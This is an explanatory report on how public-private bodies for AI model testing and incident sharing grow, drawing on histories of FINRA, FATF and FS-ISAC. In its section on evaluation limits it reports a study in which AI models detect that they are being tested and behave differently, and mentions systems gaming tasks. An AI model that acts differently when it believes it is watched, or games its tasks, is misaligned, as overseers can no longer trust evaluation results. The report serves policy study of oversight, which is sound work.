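# How Public-Private Bodies for AI Evaluation and Incident Sharing Widen Their Membership and Mandate

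## What these bodies do and the ways in which they can grow

Public-private bodies for AI evaluation and incident sharing are organisations through which governments and AI developers test advanced AI models together, warn each other of failures and attacks, and agree on common methods for testing and sharing warnings. An AI model is the trained software behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, though the exact definition varies between bodies and laws. Some of these bodies are government offices that sign agreements with firms, while others belong to the firms and involve officials. Most started with a few members, one narrow task and no power to compel anyone, and several have changed considerably since.

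### Why neither side can do the work alone

The firms have the models and most of the people who understand them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, lists what a developer knows and an official usually does not: which data the model was trained on, what safety problems arose during development, and how the model did in the company's own tests. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Outsiders cannot easily build a copy, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

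Governments know things about weapons that they cannot publish. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote in 2025 that the secrecy around nuclear weapons makes it hard for a private company to assess nuclear risk by itself. Staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration therefore spent a year probing Claude in a secure setting, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs it was allowed to see. Anthropic turned the list into a filter for suspicious conversations. Because the agency could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, they tested the filter on several hundred invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use, however, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East.

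Governments can also make rules that bind every competitor, a power only public authorities have. A company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and the harm from a bad model often falls on people who never bought it, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Binding rules remove the disadvantage of being careful, at least inside one jurisdiction. The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act, for instance, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the think tank BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* briefing.

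### Testing, warning and agreeing on methods

Joint bodies do three jobs, and a body may take on one without the others. An evaluation body tests models or sets the methods others use to test them. Much of this work is pre-release testing, in which an outside party examines a model before the public can use it. The US testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, often receives versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from its parent agency, NIST. This lets testers see what the model can do, when otherwise they might learn only how well it refuses.

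An incident-sharing body passes on reports of failures, attacks, near misses and vulnerabilities. Rival companies have reason to share these reports because a flaw that one firm finds may well exist elsewhere. A small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, and even models from different companies may share weaknesses. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) argues that countries, as well as companies, may gain from telling others when they discover that a new system could help criminals worldwide, because the others can then guard against it. It also notes that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model are themselves sensitive, so a detailed warning can show people how to misuse the model.

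These bodies' remaining job is to agree on standards. The business magazine Raconteur reports that government institutes in different countries have used different tests, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, which submitted models to the British institute, objected to the mismatch with its US counterpart. Standards also cover the conditions of a test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) groups an outside tester's needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions of this kind and covers conflicts of interest.

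Testing takes skilled staff and access to unreleased models, while standards work can go ahead without either. Incident sharing depends on trust, and a firm may hesitate to report a failure to the office that will test its next model.

### What an evaluation is, and what it cannot show

*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published by the British government's AI Safety Institute, defines an evaluation as an assessment of an AI system's capabilities, using any of several techniques. Testers may put large sets of questions to the model and score the answers. Experts may try to break its safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. Researchers may measure how much further a person gets with a harmful task using the model than using a web search. Or they may give a task to an AI agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, and measure how much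 of it the agent completes.

An evaluation result describes one model under one set of conditions. The biochemist Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that picking Vientiane from a list that also contains London, Paris and Rome is easier than naming the capital of Laos from memory. A high multiple-choice score may therefore overstate what a model can do. A low score can mislead too, because models that fail a bare test often succeed once testers supply better tools or prompts. For that reason, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, treats any capability claim that omits how the testers set the model up as a claim about that set-up only.

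A newer difficulty is that models increasingly detect tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers tested whether six models heed warnings and compared the results with the same models' behavior in roughly similar situations from real programming work. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57 to 84% of the test runs and in 5 to 24% of the real cases. The models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test, apparently because many runs rested on a wrong guess about what the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they had inferred the true purpose and 23% when they had inferred the opposite. The study is modest, with six models and only approximately matched cases, but it undermines the assumption that test awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

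The British institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute, describes independent evaluations as a snapshot and considers the science too young for them to certify a model as safe. Evaluations can still produce limited findings that a body can act on. For example, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems, when they game a task, are not pursuing a very long-term goal beyond it.

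### Four things that can change

A body can grow in membership, mandate, authority or permanence. Membership is who takes part, whether by invitation, by application or because the law requires it. Mandate is the subjects the body covers and the tasks it may carry out. Authority is its power over its members, which ranges from none to being able to block a product or expel a firm. Permanence is how hard the body is to end, which depends on its legal basis, funding and any expiry date.

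An invented body, the Joint Model Testing Board, shows how these come apart.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Three developers and a ministry, by invitation | Eleven developers and the ministry, by application | Fourteen developers; the law obliges every firm above a certain size to join |
| Mandate | Tests for help with cyberattacks | Tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons; incident reports | Incident reports and testing standards; a state laboratory now does the tests |
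| Authority | Members must answer each finding in writing | Members may answer if they wish | Fines and suspension, if a regulator agrees |
| Permanence | Two-year agreement; the ministry pays | Second two-year agreement; members pay fees | Act of parliament with no expiry date |

By year 3 the board has nearly quadrupled its developer membership and taken on new work, but it dropped the one duty it had imposed in order to attract the newcomers. It also depends on fees from the firms whose models it tests, and it could still lapse within two years. In year 6 it gains a secure legal footing and real power, including the power to fine developers, but it also loses the model testing for which its founders set it up.

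In practice, these bodies also grow unevenly. The US testing centre had agreements with two developers in 2024 and five by May 2026, as MeriTalk reported, but product improvements based on its tests remained voluntary.

### Adding tasks and changing purpose

The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen study this kind of piecemeal change in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. They start with Britain's House of Lords, which lost powers in 1911, gained a new class of appointed members in 1958 and shed most of its hereditary ones in 1999. Together, these reforms transformed the chamber without abolishing it. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four patterns of change, two of which describe most of what happens to joint bodies.

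Layering means adding new rules on top of or beside existing ones, which stay in force. In Europe, conservatives who could not dismantle public pensions added voluntary private ones alongside them, hoping the balance would shift over time. Layering had happened at the invented board by year 3, when its members kept the cyber tests and added incident reports. An added task that looks minor may still change the whole body if it comes to occupy most of the staff or gives members a different reason to join.

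Conversion puts existing rules to a new use without changing them. Suppose a new minister told the board in year 2 to run its cyber tests chiefly to learn which domestic models would be useful for attacking other countries' networks. The founding agreement would still read "tests for help with cyberattacks", but the organisation's purpose would have changed. New leaders or a new coalition often bring about conversion, but people whom an institution disadvantages can also do so by exploiting vague wording. Interpretation can also strengthen a body. The US Congress deliberately gave the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission weak powers when it created the agency in 1964, but officials, civil rights groups and courts together stretched the law into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

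Mahoney and Thelen also predict that layering is likely where defenders of the existing arrangement can block change and the rules leave little room for interpretation, and that conversion is likely where defenders are weak and the rules are loose. This suggests that a voluntary AI body whose founding firms can each walk out will tend to add tasks without reopening its original terms. An office that rests on a short, loosely worded instruction from one minister is a candidate for conversion. The theory draws on studies of parliaments, pensions and civil rights law, so applying it to AI bodies is an analogy, and some cases will mix the patterns. For example, when a government rewrites an office's founding order along with its purpose, it is replacing rules, which Mahoney and Thelen call displacement.

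Their remaining pattern, drift, occurs when rules stay the same but circumstances change, so that the rules have a different effect. Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power each time it answers. A body that used such a training threshold to define its members could therefore stop covering some capable models, even if its rules stayed the same.

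### Why growth is not the same as success

A body succeeds if dangerous models get caught, flaws get fixed and firms act on warnings. Membership, mandate, authority and permanence are at best means to those ends, though they are much easier to measure. NIST states that the US testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but that figure alone does not show what any developer did differently afterwards.

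Widening can also make evaluations less thorough. In February 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute had about two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations, and it acknowledged that it could not evaluate every released model. With each added member or subject, such a body must hire more staff or test less deeply. Evaluators can also run short of time. AEF-1, a voluntary standard, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five for OpenAI's Astra model, got four, and cut the scope of its assessment. More evaluators can adopt the standard while AI firms still decide how much time they get.

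Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, concludes that the law should require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be, because companies now hold all the bargaining power. His argument supports giving these bodies legal authority, as do the short deadlines. But a body that can block a release because of a test result needs tests that reliably show whether a model is dangerous, and evaluators themselves say that tests cannot yet do this. The body could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and either mistake would have the force of law. This objection applies less to Kokotajlo's proposal than to a licensing scheme, because a duty to give testers access and time does not oblige anyone to treat the result as a certificate.

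The number of incident reports a body receives is also hard to interpret. If it doubles in a year, members may be having more failures or may have become more willing to admit them, and outsiders usually lack the independent figures to tell which. Bengio and colleagues find that the shortage of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well any current safety practice works.

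## How the US stockbrokers' association became a compulsory regulator, 1938 to 2007

People who want an AI body with real power over its members often point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers. A 2026 plan for a "FINRA for AI" uses it as the model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which writes and enforces rules for its own industry. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve those rules and can overturn FINRA's penalties. FINRA's predecessor started in 1939 as a voluntary association, but Congress made membership compulsory in 1983, and almost any US broker that deals with the public now has to join.

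### An industry code loses its legal force

The crash of 1929 ruined the reputation of dealers who sold securities "over the counter", directly to customers and to one another instead of on an exchange. In 1933 the Roosevelt administration invited each industry to draft a code of fair competition that would have the force of law. The dealers had reason to accept, because dishonest newcomers and secret rebates were hurting their business. The SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*, a history based on the association's early papers, reports that about 2,200 dealers favored the code and 44 opposed it. By August 1934 the committee that ran it had 2,754 members. The committee introduced examinations for salesmen, which helped protect customers from fraud, but its regional officials also tried to protect dealers from competition by stopping them from offering discounts.

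In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the law behind the codes. The SEC's chairman, Joseph Kennedy, encouraged the dealers to keep a skeleton organisation because he thought the industry should discipline itself as far as possible. Its voluntary successor had 1,617 members in 1936, according to McGowan's history *The NASD* (1974). It could not enforce its rules without legal backing, and both the dealers and the SEC concluded that they needed a statute.

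The SEC drafted most of the bill that Senator Francis Maloney introduced in January 1938. A committee of mostly large firms then bargained for more autonomy and softer wording, such as "willfully violated" in place of "violated". The committee had considerable leverage because SEC staff admitted that they did not know the market's trade practices in detail, much as officials today know less about AI models than their developers do. Congress also had a budgetary motive, because it expected that regulating the dealers directly would require many more SEC staff and branch offices and a large increase in public spending.

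The *Maloney Act* (1938) allowed an association of brokers to register with the SEC and enforce rules under its oversight. Smaller firms feared that big eastern houses would run any national body and considered setting up regional ones. The SEC's new chairman, William O. Douglas, told the organisers to build from the bottom up, and the Commission insisted on fresh elections after registration. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered on 7 August 1939 and had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, the law's framers had expected several such associations. No other appeared for decades, so dissatisfied firms had no rival association to join.

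### Voluntary membership, with a price for staying out

The Maloney Act left membership voluntary but let the association forbid its members to give outsiders better terms than they gave the general public. A broker who stayed out therefore lost the trade discount on shares and could not take part when members jointly sold a new issue. McGowan reports that most brokers needed to be members to survive economically. In 1962, about 4,750 of the 5,785 registered brokers (82%) were members.

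The Act also required the association to admit nearly everyone not guilty of past misconduct. Congress wanted to avoid the clubbiness of the stock exchanges, but this rule made it hard to keep out firms with little money or skill.

The association could inspect members' books and fine, suspend or expel them. Douglas compared the government's role to a shotgun behind the door, "loaded, well oiled", that he hoped nobody would ever use. But the SEC did step in. In 1942 it disapproved a minimum capital rule that the members had voted for. In another case, nearly 400 dealers had agreed not to sell $30 million of Indiana utility bonds below a set price. The bonds took 103 days to sell, when similar issues took 11, and many dealers cut their prices. The association punished them, but the SEC set the penalties aside because the Act forbade the association to fix prices. Without a supervisor, the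 association would have enforced a price agreement against dealers who offered customers a better deal.

The association did little routine enforcement in the early years. It found that visiting every member would cost too much, and wartime labor shortages led it to use questionnaires instead. These showed whether a firm charged unfair mark-ups, but did not detect bad advice or "churning", in which a broker trades a customer's account heavily to earn commissions. As staff became available, the association aimed to examine a third of its members each year.

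### More staff and more tasks after 1963

Problems with dealers on the floor of the American Stock Exchange led the SEC to review the markets broadly in the Special Study, which it published in 1963. Its researchers concluded that self-regulatory bodies naturally tend to protect their members and work poorly unless the SEC watches them closely. The NASD's volunteer committees were so busy with disciplinary cases that they had little time for policy. The association had only 112 employees at the end of 1960, and nine of its 13 districts had no permanent examiner until 1962. A ceiling on each firm's dues made matters worse. The SEC (1963) calculated that the ceiling had cost the association more than $750,000 over seven years, when its annual budget was below $3 million.

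The association began to change before the Special Study appeared. Its 1963 budget provided for 163 employees. It made the salesmen's examination harder, and the failure rate rose from about 1% to 33%. The Special Study gave it little credit for initiative, arguing that its progress had come when the SEC or Congress was about to act.

The *Securities Acts Amendments of 1964* required the association to set standards of training and competence, and let it punish individual brokers directly. Until then it had to bring a case against the broker's firm first, which it was reluctant to do when the firm was innocent. Membership stayed optional, but brokers outside the association came under direct SEC regulation, with a separate examination and fees. Some mutual fund sellers had opposed compulsory membership because their competitors would be regulating them. The number of firms that chose regulation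 by the SEC alone fell from 455 in 1969 to 276 in mid-1973, when the association had roughly 3,700 members.

The association remained a trade group as well as a regulator. In a letter to a congressional committee chairman, SEC commissioner Manuel Cohen complained that the association's 1966 annual report contained five pages on protecting members' financial interests, followed by one paragraph on each of its main regulatory jobs.

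### The 1975 and 1983 laws

Many brokerage firms failed in the early 1970s, partly because of fraudulent management, and Congress investigated the whole industry. One House subcommittee proposed that the association examine every broker in the country, including members of the exchanges. Congress decided to keep self-regulation. According to the SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation*, a 2004 review of the system, legislators thought direct federal regulation would be ineffective on such a scale.

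*Public Law 94-29* (1975) strengthened the SEC's supervision of self-regulatory bodies. One stated aim was to make the SEC's authority uniform across all of them. Before 1975 the SEC could block a rule, but it had few ways to deal with a body that neglected its duties. It could make rules of its own or end the body's registration, and it rarely did either. The 1975 law required SEC approval before a body's rules took effect and let the SEC amend those rules itself. It also allowed the SEC to censure a body and limit its activities. These milder powers made supervision more credible, because a supervisor that can only abolish a regulator is unlikely to act over a moderate failure.

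Congress made membership compulsory through one clause of *Public Law 98-38* (1983), a short act that deals mostly with filing fees and travel expenses. The clause made it unlawful for a broker to trade most securities without belonging to a registered association, unless the broker traded only on an exchange of which it was a member. The House passed the bill on 17 May and the Senate on 25 May. It became law on 6 June, and the membership clause took effect six months later. The SEC kept the power to exempt firms.

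The clause applied to every broker but affected only a few. The discount rule had brought most firms in long before, and the remaining outsiders already had to pass examinations and pay fees to the SEC. This matters for anyone who cites FINRA as a precedent, because Congress required the last firms to join a body that had been working for 44 years, rather than creating a new one and forcing an unwilling industry to join.

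Later changes closed smaller gaps. Since 2010, a broker's registration has taken effect only once the broker has joined an association or exchange, according to a note to the statute on the legal reference site CustomsMobile. In August 2023 the SEC (2023) narrowed an exemption that had let some firms trade on their own account across several markets without joining the association.

### The market makers and the 1996 reforms

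The association also owned a stock market, Nasdaq, which it had founded in 1971. By 1996 Nasdaq was the second largest in the country, with nearly 6,000 listed securities. It relied on market makers, dealers who constantly offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap, called the spread, is part of the dealer's income and a cost to the investor.

Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published evidence that dealers in many Nasdaq shares were avoiding odd eighths, so that a share might trade at $20 1/4 or $20 1/2 but never at $20 3/8. This kept the spread at a quarter of a dollar or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a one-eighth spread.

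The SEC opened an inquiry that autumn and reviewed thousands of hours of recorded calls between traders. It found that some dealers harassed or refused to trade with others who broke the convention, and that many failed to honor their own published prices. The Justice Department found no explicit agreement among all the dealers, but the SEC argued in its 1996 report that the practice harmed investors either way.

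Much of the report concerned the association itself, which knew of facts pointing to the convention by 1990 but did not investigate properly. Its managers treated wide spreads mainly as a commercial problem, worrying that they would drive companies to list on the New York Stock Exchange. Market makers had a lot of influence inside the association. Local committees of members decided which cases to bring, judged the accused and approved new applicants, who might be their competitors. The association was lax with market makers who broke trading rules but pursued firms that used an automated system for small orders, a practice market makers disliked.

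The association settled without admitting or denying the findings. Its review committee, led by former senator Warren Rudman, had already recommended separating the regulator from the market, and the association did so by creating two subsidiaries. The SEC required further changes, including an independent audit staff and professional hearing officers to preside over disciplinary cases. The association also committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement. Its new board had nine to 13 governors, most of them from outside the industry (SEC, 1996).

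These reforms went further than anything since 1975, but they left room for dispute about who counted as a public director. An independent auditor appointed under the settlement later criticised the association for having too few. The association was counting directors of brokerage firms as public members, even though the SEC had said in 1997 that they should be classed as industry members.

### The merger that created FINRA

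The New York Stock Exchange had its own regulatory arm, so a firm that belonged to both the exchange and the association faced two enforcement systems and two sets of sometimes inconsistent rules. The exchange had also come under a for-profit parent, which raised doubts about how freely its regulators could act against important customers. In November 2006 the two organisations announced that they would combine their regulation of member firms. Christopher Cox, then chairman of the SEC, expected the merger to reduce duplication and protect investors better.

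FINRA began work on 30 July 2007 with about 5,000 member firms, 666,000 registered representatives and 3,000 employees, according to *The Institution of Experience*. Its mandate covered licensing and examining brokers and settling their disputes with customers. It also policed trading under contract for several exchanges, including Nasdaq, which was now a client.

Dividing power on the board was difficult because small and large firms had fought over it for years. Under the new by-laws that the SEC (2007) approved, firms with up to 150 registered staff elect three governors, firms with 500 or more elect three, and firms in between elect one. Three more industry governors are appointed to represent particular kinds of business. These ten industry governors sit with the chief executive and 11 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a broker. The two merging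 organisations chose the first public governors, and after a three-year transition the board itself was to appoint their successors.

Members therefore elect only seven of the 22 governors. Richard Ketchum, the board's first chairman, defended this as an important change from the old association, because most governors no longer had to fear losing their seats if they angered members. This arrangement also makes FINRA less answerable to the firms that fund it. No reform has both given members a strong say and kept them from steering enforcement, so each has had to favor one of these aims.

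### How FINRA regulates a firm today

The association files a new rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it, so critics can make their case to a government agency before the rule binds anyone. The association filed the 2007 by-laws on 19 March, and the SEC published them a week later and received 80 letters. The association answered the objections twice before the SEC approved the change on 26 July.

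Examiners then check whether firms comply by visiting offices, inspecting records, reviewing finances and looking at how staff sell to customers. In 1973, the association examined 3,737 main offices, expelled 61 firms and barred 183 people. If examiners find a violation, FINRA may offer a settlement or bring a formal complaint before a panel led by a professional hearing officer. Under the 1996 settlement, people from the industry still formed the majority of each panel, because the SEC wanted to keep their knowledge of the market.

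A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court of appeals. The SEC can reduce or cancel a penalty but cannot increase it. Fines work because membership is compulsory. A firm that refuses to pay risks suspension or expulsion, and an expelled firm has no other association to join.

Members pay for nearly all of this. The association has always based its fees on measures such as a firm's sales and number of registered staff, and the SEC has power over the fee schedule. Fines brought in about $472,000 in 1973, roughly 4% of the association's income, so it did not depend on them at that time. FINRA had a budget of about $1.5 billion and 4,382 employees in 2025.

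### Why investment advisers stayed outside

FINRA failed to extend its mandate to investment advisers, who charge for advice or for managing a portfolio. They answer to the SEC or to state regulators and have no self-regulatory organisation. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress asked the SEC to study whether advisers needed more examinations. The agency was examining only about one adviser in ten each year. In January 2011 its staff offered Congress three options: charge advisers fees to fund more SEC examinations, require them to join a self-regulatory organisation, or let FINRA examine the firms that were both brokers and advisers.

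FINRA wanted to oversee investment advisers. In April 2012 Spencer Bachus, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, introduced a bill requiring many advisers with ordinary retail clients to join a new kind of association under the SEC. Advisers' groups opposed it, arguing that a second regulator would cost more than expanding the SEC's own work and that small firms would suffer most. They also said that FINRA was used to policing sales under detailed rules, whereas advisers already had a broad legal duty to act in their clients' interest. State regulators also objected. Maxine Waters, a Democrat on the committee, proposed the fee option instead, and Bachus never brought his bill to a committee vote.

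The dealers of the 1930s had already run a code, wanted legal force behind it and helped to write the 1938 statute. The advisers, by contrast, had no comparable association to protect, were content with their existing supervisor and could point to a cheaper alternative. FINRA's long record as a regulator of brokers did not persuade them, and may have made them more wary.

### Capture and accountability

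The most persistent criticism is that a regulator paid for and partly run by an industry will go easy on it. The Special Study warned of this in 1963, and events in the 1990s confirmed the warning. In its 2004 review, the SEC accepted that the conflict of interest is inherent and listed weak enforcement and badly aimed rules among the possible results. The danger grows when a few firms dominate. One member supplied about 47% of transaction charges on the small National Stock Exchange in 2003, which gave the exchange an obvious reason not to upset that member. A self-regulator for an industry with only a handful of firms would have this problem from the start.

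Defenders reply that the realistic alternative is a much larger government agency, which would cost taxpayers more and might understand the business less. They add that a private body can punish conduct that is unethical but legal. The NASD's rules required members to observe "just and equitable principles of trade", a standard that McGowan traces to the industry code of the 1930s. The SEC concluded in its 2004 review that the system had on the whole worked well. But the SEC's workload depends on the system, and in both 1963 and 1996 it took outsiders to expose the worst problems. The record supports the narrower conclusion that self-regulation of brokers has worked tolerably when the SEC was watching closely.

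Critics also complain that FINRA is hard to hold to account. Firms cannot escape its power, yet voters do not elect its governors, the president does not appoint them and Congress does not set its budget. The broker Boustead Securities and others sued in Delaware in 2026 to stop a disciplinary case. According to *FINRA Under Fire*, by the law firm Shumaker, they argue that a public complaint from FINRA can cut a firm off from the market immediately, before the SEC or a court has reviewed it.

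### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

These complaints reached the courts as constitutional claims. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that the brokerage firm Alpine Securities had misused customers' money and charged them unreasonable fees. FINRA fined it $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. FINRA later accused the firm of breaking a cease-and-desist order 35,000 times and began a faster expulsion proceeding, according to Public Citizen's *DC Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to FINRA*. Alpine sued in October 2022.

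One of Alpine's arguments concerns delegation. Congress may let a private body help to regulate, but courts have required a government agency to keep control. A second is that FINRA's staff exercise significant federal power without the appointment that the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires. Alpine also claims a right to a jury before paying a penalty. That argument became stronger in 2024, when the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go to court to seek civil penalties for fraud.

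FINRA has to argue both that it is a private company, so the rules on appointing officials do not apply to it, and that the government supervises it closely, so Congress has not handed public power to a private group. Alpine attacks this combination, arguing that FINRA is partly private and partly public.

The appeals court in Washington ruled unanimously on 22 November 2024 that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision, but split two to one on the wider question of FINRA's authority, as Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) reports. An expulsion that takes effect immediately can destroy a firm before any government official has looked at the case, and a successful appeal may come too late. The majority did not decide the Appointments Clause claim. FINRA can still investigate, fine and discipline firms, but it loses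 some of the speed that supporters consider an advantage of a private regulator.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but this was not an endorsement of FINRA. According to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*, the government had opposed Alpine's petition, arguing that an early-stage dispute over an injunction was poorly suited to settling such a large question. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) called FINRA "something of a constitutional anomaly" but predicted that it would survive for the foreseeable future.

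The case went back to the district court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's complaint on 23 April 2026. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) explains that the eighth claim, on jury trials, would have to go directly to an appeals court. Alpine said it would appeal.

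Other brokers are pressing similar arguments. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a broker whom FINRA had penalised asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to its in-house fines. The broker argues that raising constitutional objections with the SEC first was futile. If the Court took the case and required juries, FINRA would have to seek contested fines in court and would lose much of its speed and cost advantage over a government agency.

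## How financial information-sharing groups and task forces grew, 1989 to 2026

FINRA's power over brokers rests on an act of Congress. Three other bodies grew a great deal without comparable power over their members. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, grew because governments kept giving it new threats to deal with. The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), through which financial firms warn one another of cyberattacks, grew by selling a service that smaller and foreign firms wanted. Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT), which brings banks and police together, grew out of a short pilot, helped by a law that already allowed banks to pass on customers' details.

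### A task force with an expiry date

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as legitimate income. In the 1980s drug traffickers moved their profits through ordinary banks, and many countries had no law that let the authorities pursue the money. The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989 to study the problem and recommend a response. According to FATF's 30th-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), it began with 16 members: the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries that had experience of money laundering or particular reason to worry about it, including Switzerland and Luxembourg. Only governments and regional organisations can belong. FATF consults banks but gives them no vote.

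Within a year the members agreed on 40 recommendations. These called on countries to make laundering a crime and to have banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. From 1991 the members also monitored one another, first through self-assessment and then through peer reviews.

FATF's mandate then widened in steps. In 1996 it expanded from drug money to the proceeds of all serious crime, according to CTIF-CFI's *FATF*, a summary by Belgium's financial intelligence unit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 it took on terrorist financing and within months added eight special recommendations, later nine, to the original 40. It added the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012, with Iran and North Korea in mind, and extended its standards to virtual assets such as bitcoin in 2018. Lokmat Times' *FATF Ministers reiterate commitment to tackle illicit finance through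 coordinated action* (2026) reports that ministers agreed in April 2026 to focus on fraud.

Each time governments had a new worry, FATF already had most of the tools to address it. Banks check identities and report odd payments in much the same way whether the customer is a drug dealer or a terrorist, so adding a task was cheaper than founding another body. An AI evaluation body saves less this way, because testing a model's knowledge of biology takes different experts from testing its skill at hacking.

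Twelve members joined FATF by 1992, bringing the total to 28, but the next 12 took about three decades, and ministers welcomed Indonesia as the 40th in 2024. Most other countries take part through nine regional bodies, which hold associate membership, endorse the same recommendations and review their own members. By 2019 this network covered 205 jurisdictions. The regional bodies attend FATF's meetings and working groups, but only full members make up the plenary, which adopts the standards by consensus. FATF can therefore reach nearly every country without negotiating each standard among 200 governments.

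### From renewable terms to an open-ended mandate

FATF operated under five fixed terms, which the legal commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* lists as 1989–1994, 1994–1999, 1999–2004, 2004–2012 and 2012–2020. Members had to agree to each renewal and could have let the body lapse.

FATF's members granted it longer terms as its work grew. BFSB's *FATF Renews Mandate* (2004) reports that members justified the first eight-year term by pointing to the addition of terrorist financing and the need for stability. They also wanted FATF to keep its activities focused, so renewal let them question its priorities as well as whether it should continue. The expiry dates probably did not cause the mandate to widen, since the 1996 and 2001 changes both came mid-term and only the 2012 addition coincided with a renewal.

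FATF (2019) told the G20 that it had begun a review in 2016 to strengthen its governance and legal status. Ministers then made its mandate open-ended from 2020, explaining in the *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019) that FATF had evolved from a temporary forum into a lasting political commitment. They also doubled the president's term to two years and agreed to meet every two years. The secretariat, which started with three full-time staff, had about 50 by then.

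An open-ended mandate makes FATF harder to end, because opponents can no longer wait for its term to run out. FATF still depends on a political agreement among ministers, rather than a treaty, and on continued funding from its members. In 2024 the ministers promised more core funding to make the budget sustainable and continued to welcome voluntary contributions (FATF (2024)).

### Pressure on countries outside

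Since 2000, FATF, which cannot fine governments, has published the names of countries whose defences against money laundering it considers seriously weak. It can review a country that refuses to join a regional body, delays publication of its evaluation, is nominated by a member, or scores badly, for instance by falling well short on 20 or more of the 40 recommendations. FATF then seeks a high-level political commitment from the country and agrees an action plan with deadlines. For the most serious cases, it calls on all countries to make their banks apply extra checks or to take further countermeasures.

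Banks and regulators in other countries impose the penalty. They treat business with a listed country as risky, so its trading partners face higher costs or stop dealing with it. FATF listed both Israel and Russia in 2000. Russia reformed and became a member in 2002–03, and Israel followed in December 2018. Shlomit Wagman, who led Israel's delegation, credited FATF's monitoring and pressure with an extensive revision of the country's laws.

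By February 2019 FATF had reviewed 81 countries and publicly named 69, of which 44 had made the required reforms and left the process. These are FATF's own figures, and they count reforms, not reductions in laundering. In the 2019 mandate the ministers admitted that few countries had fully shown that their authorities could find out who really owns a company. Public naming also relies on access to major financial centres, which few economies can do without. An AI body could copy this method only if customers, insurers or cloud providers were willing to avoid the developers it named.

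Banks can also overreact to the rules. FATF acknowledges in its history that some countries still apply them more strictly than it intends, which can leave refugees and poor people who lack the usual identity documents unable to open an account. In 2017 FATF issued guidance urging countries to use the flexibility in its recommendations.

### Paid membership at FS-ISAC

A US presidential commission reported in 1997 that private companies owned most of the country's critical infrastructure, such as power, banking and telecommunications, so the government could not protect it alone. In May 1998 President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63. It required the federal agency responsible for each sector to find a coordinator to represent the industry, according to NDISAC, the defence industry's sharing centre. The government was seeking voluntary cooperation, although AML-CFT's *About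 FS-ISAC* describes the directive as a mandate to share information.

Financial firms responded first. Security Boulevard's *FS-ISAC at Twenty* recounts that Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers launched FS-ISAC in October 1999 and that many later information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, followed its example. The government prompted its creation but did not run it, and FS-ISAC is a non-profit that its members own. The proposed AI-ISAC is named after the same model.

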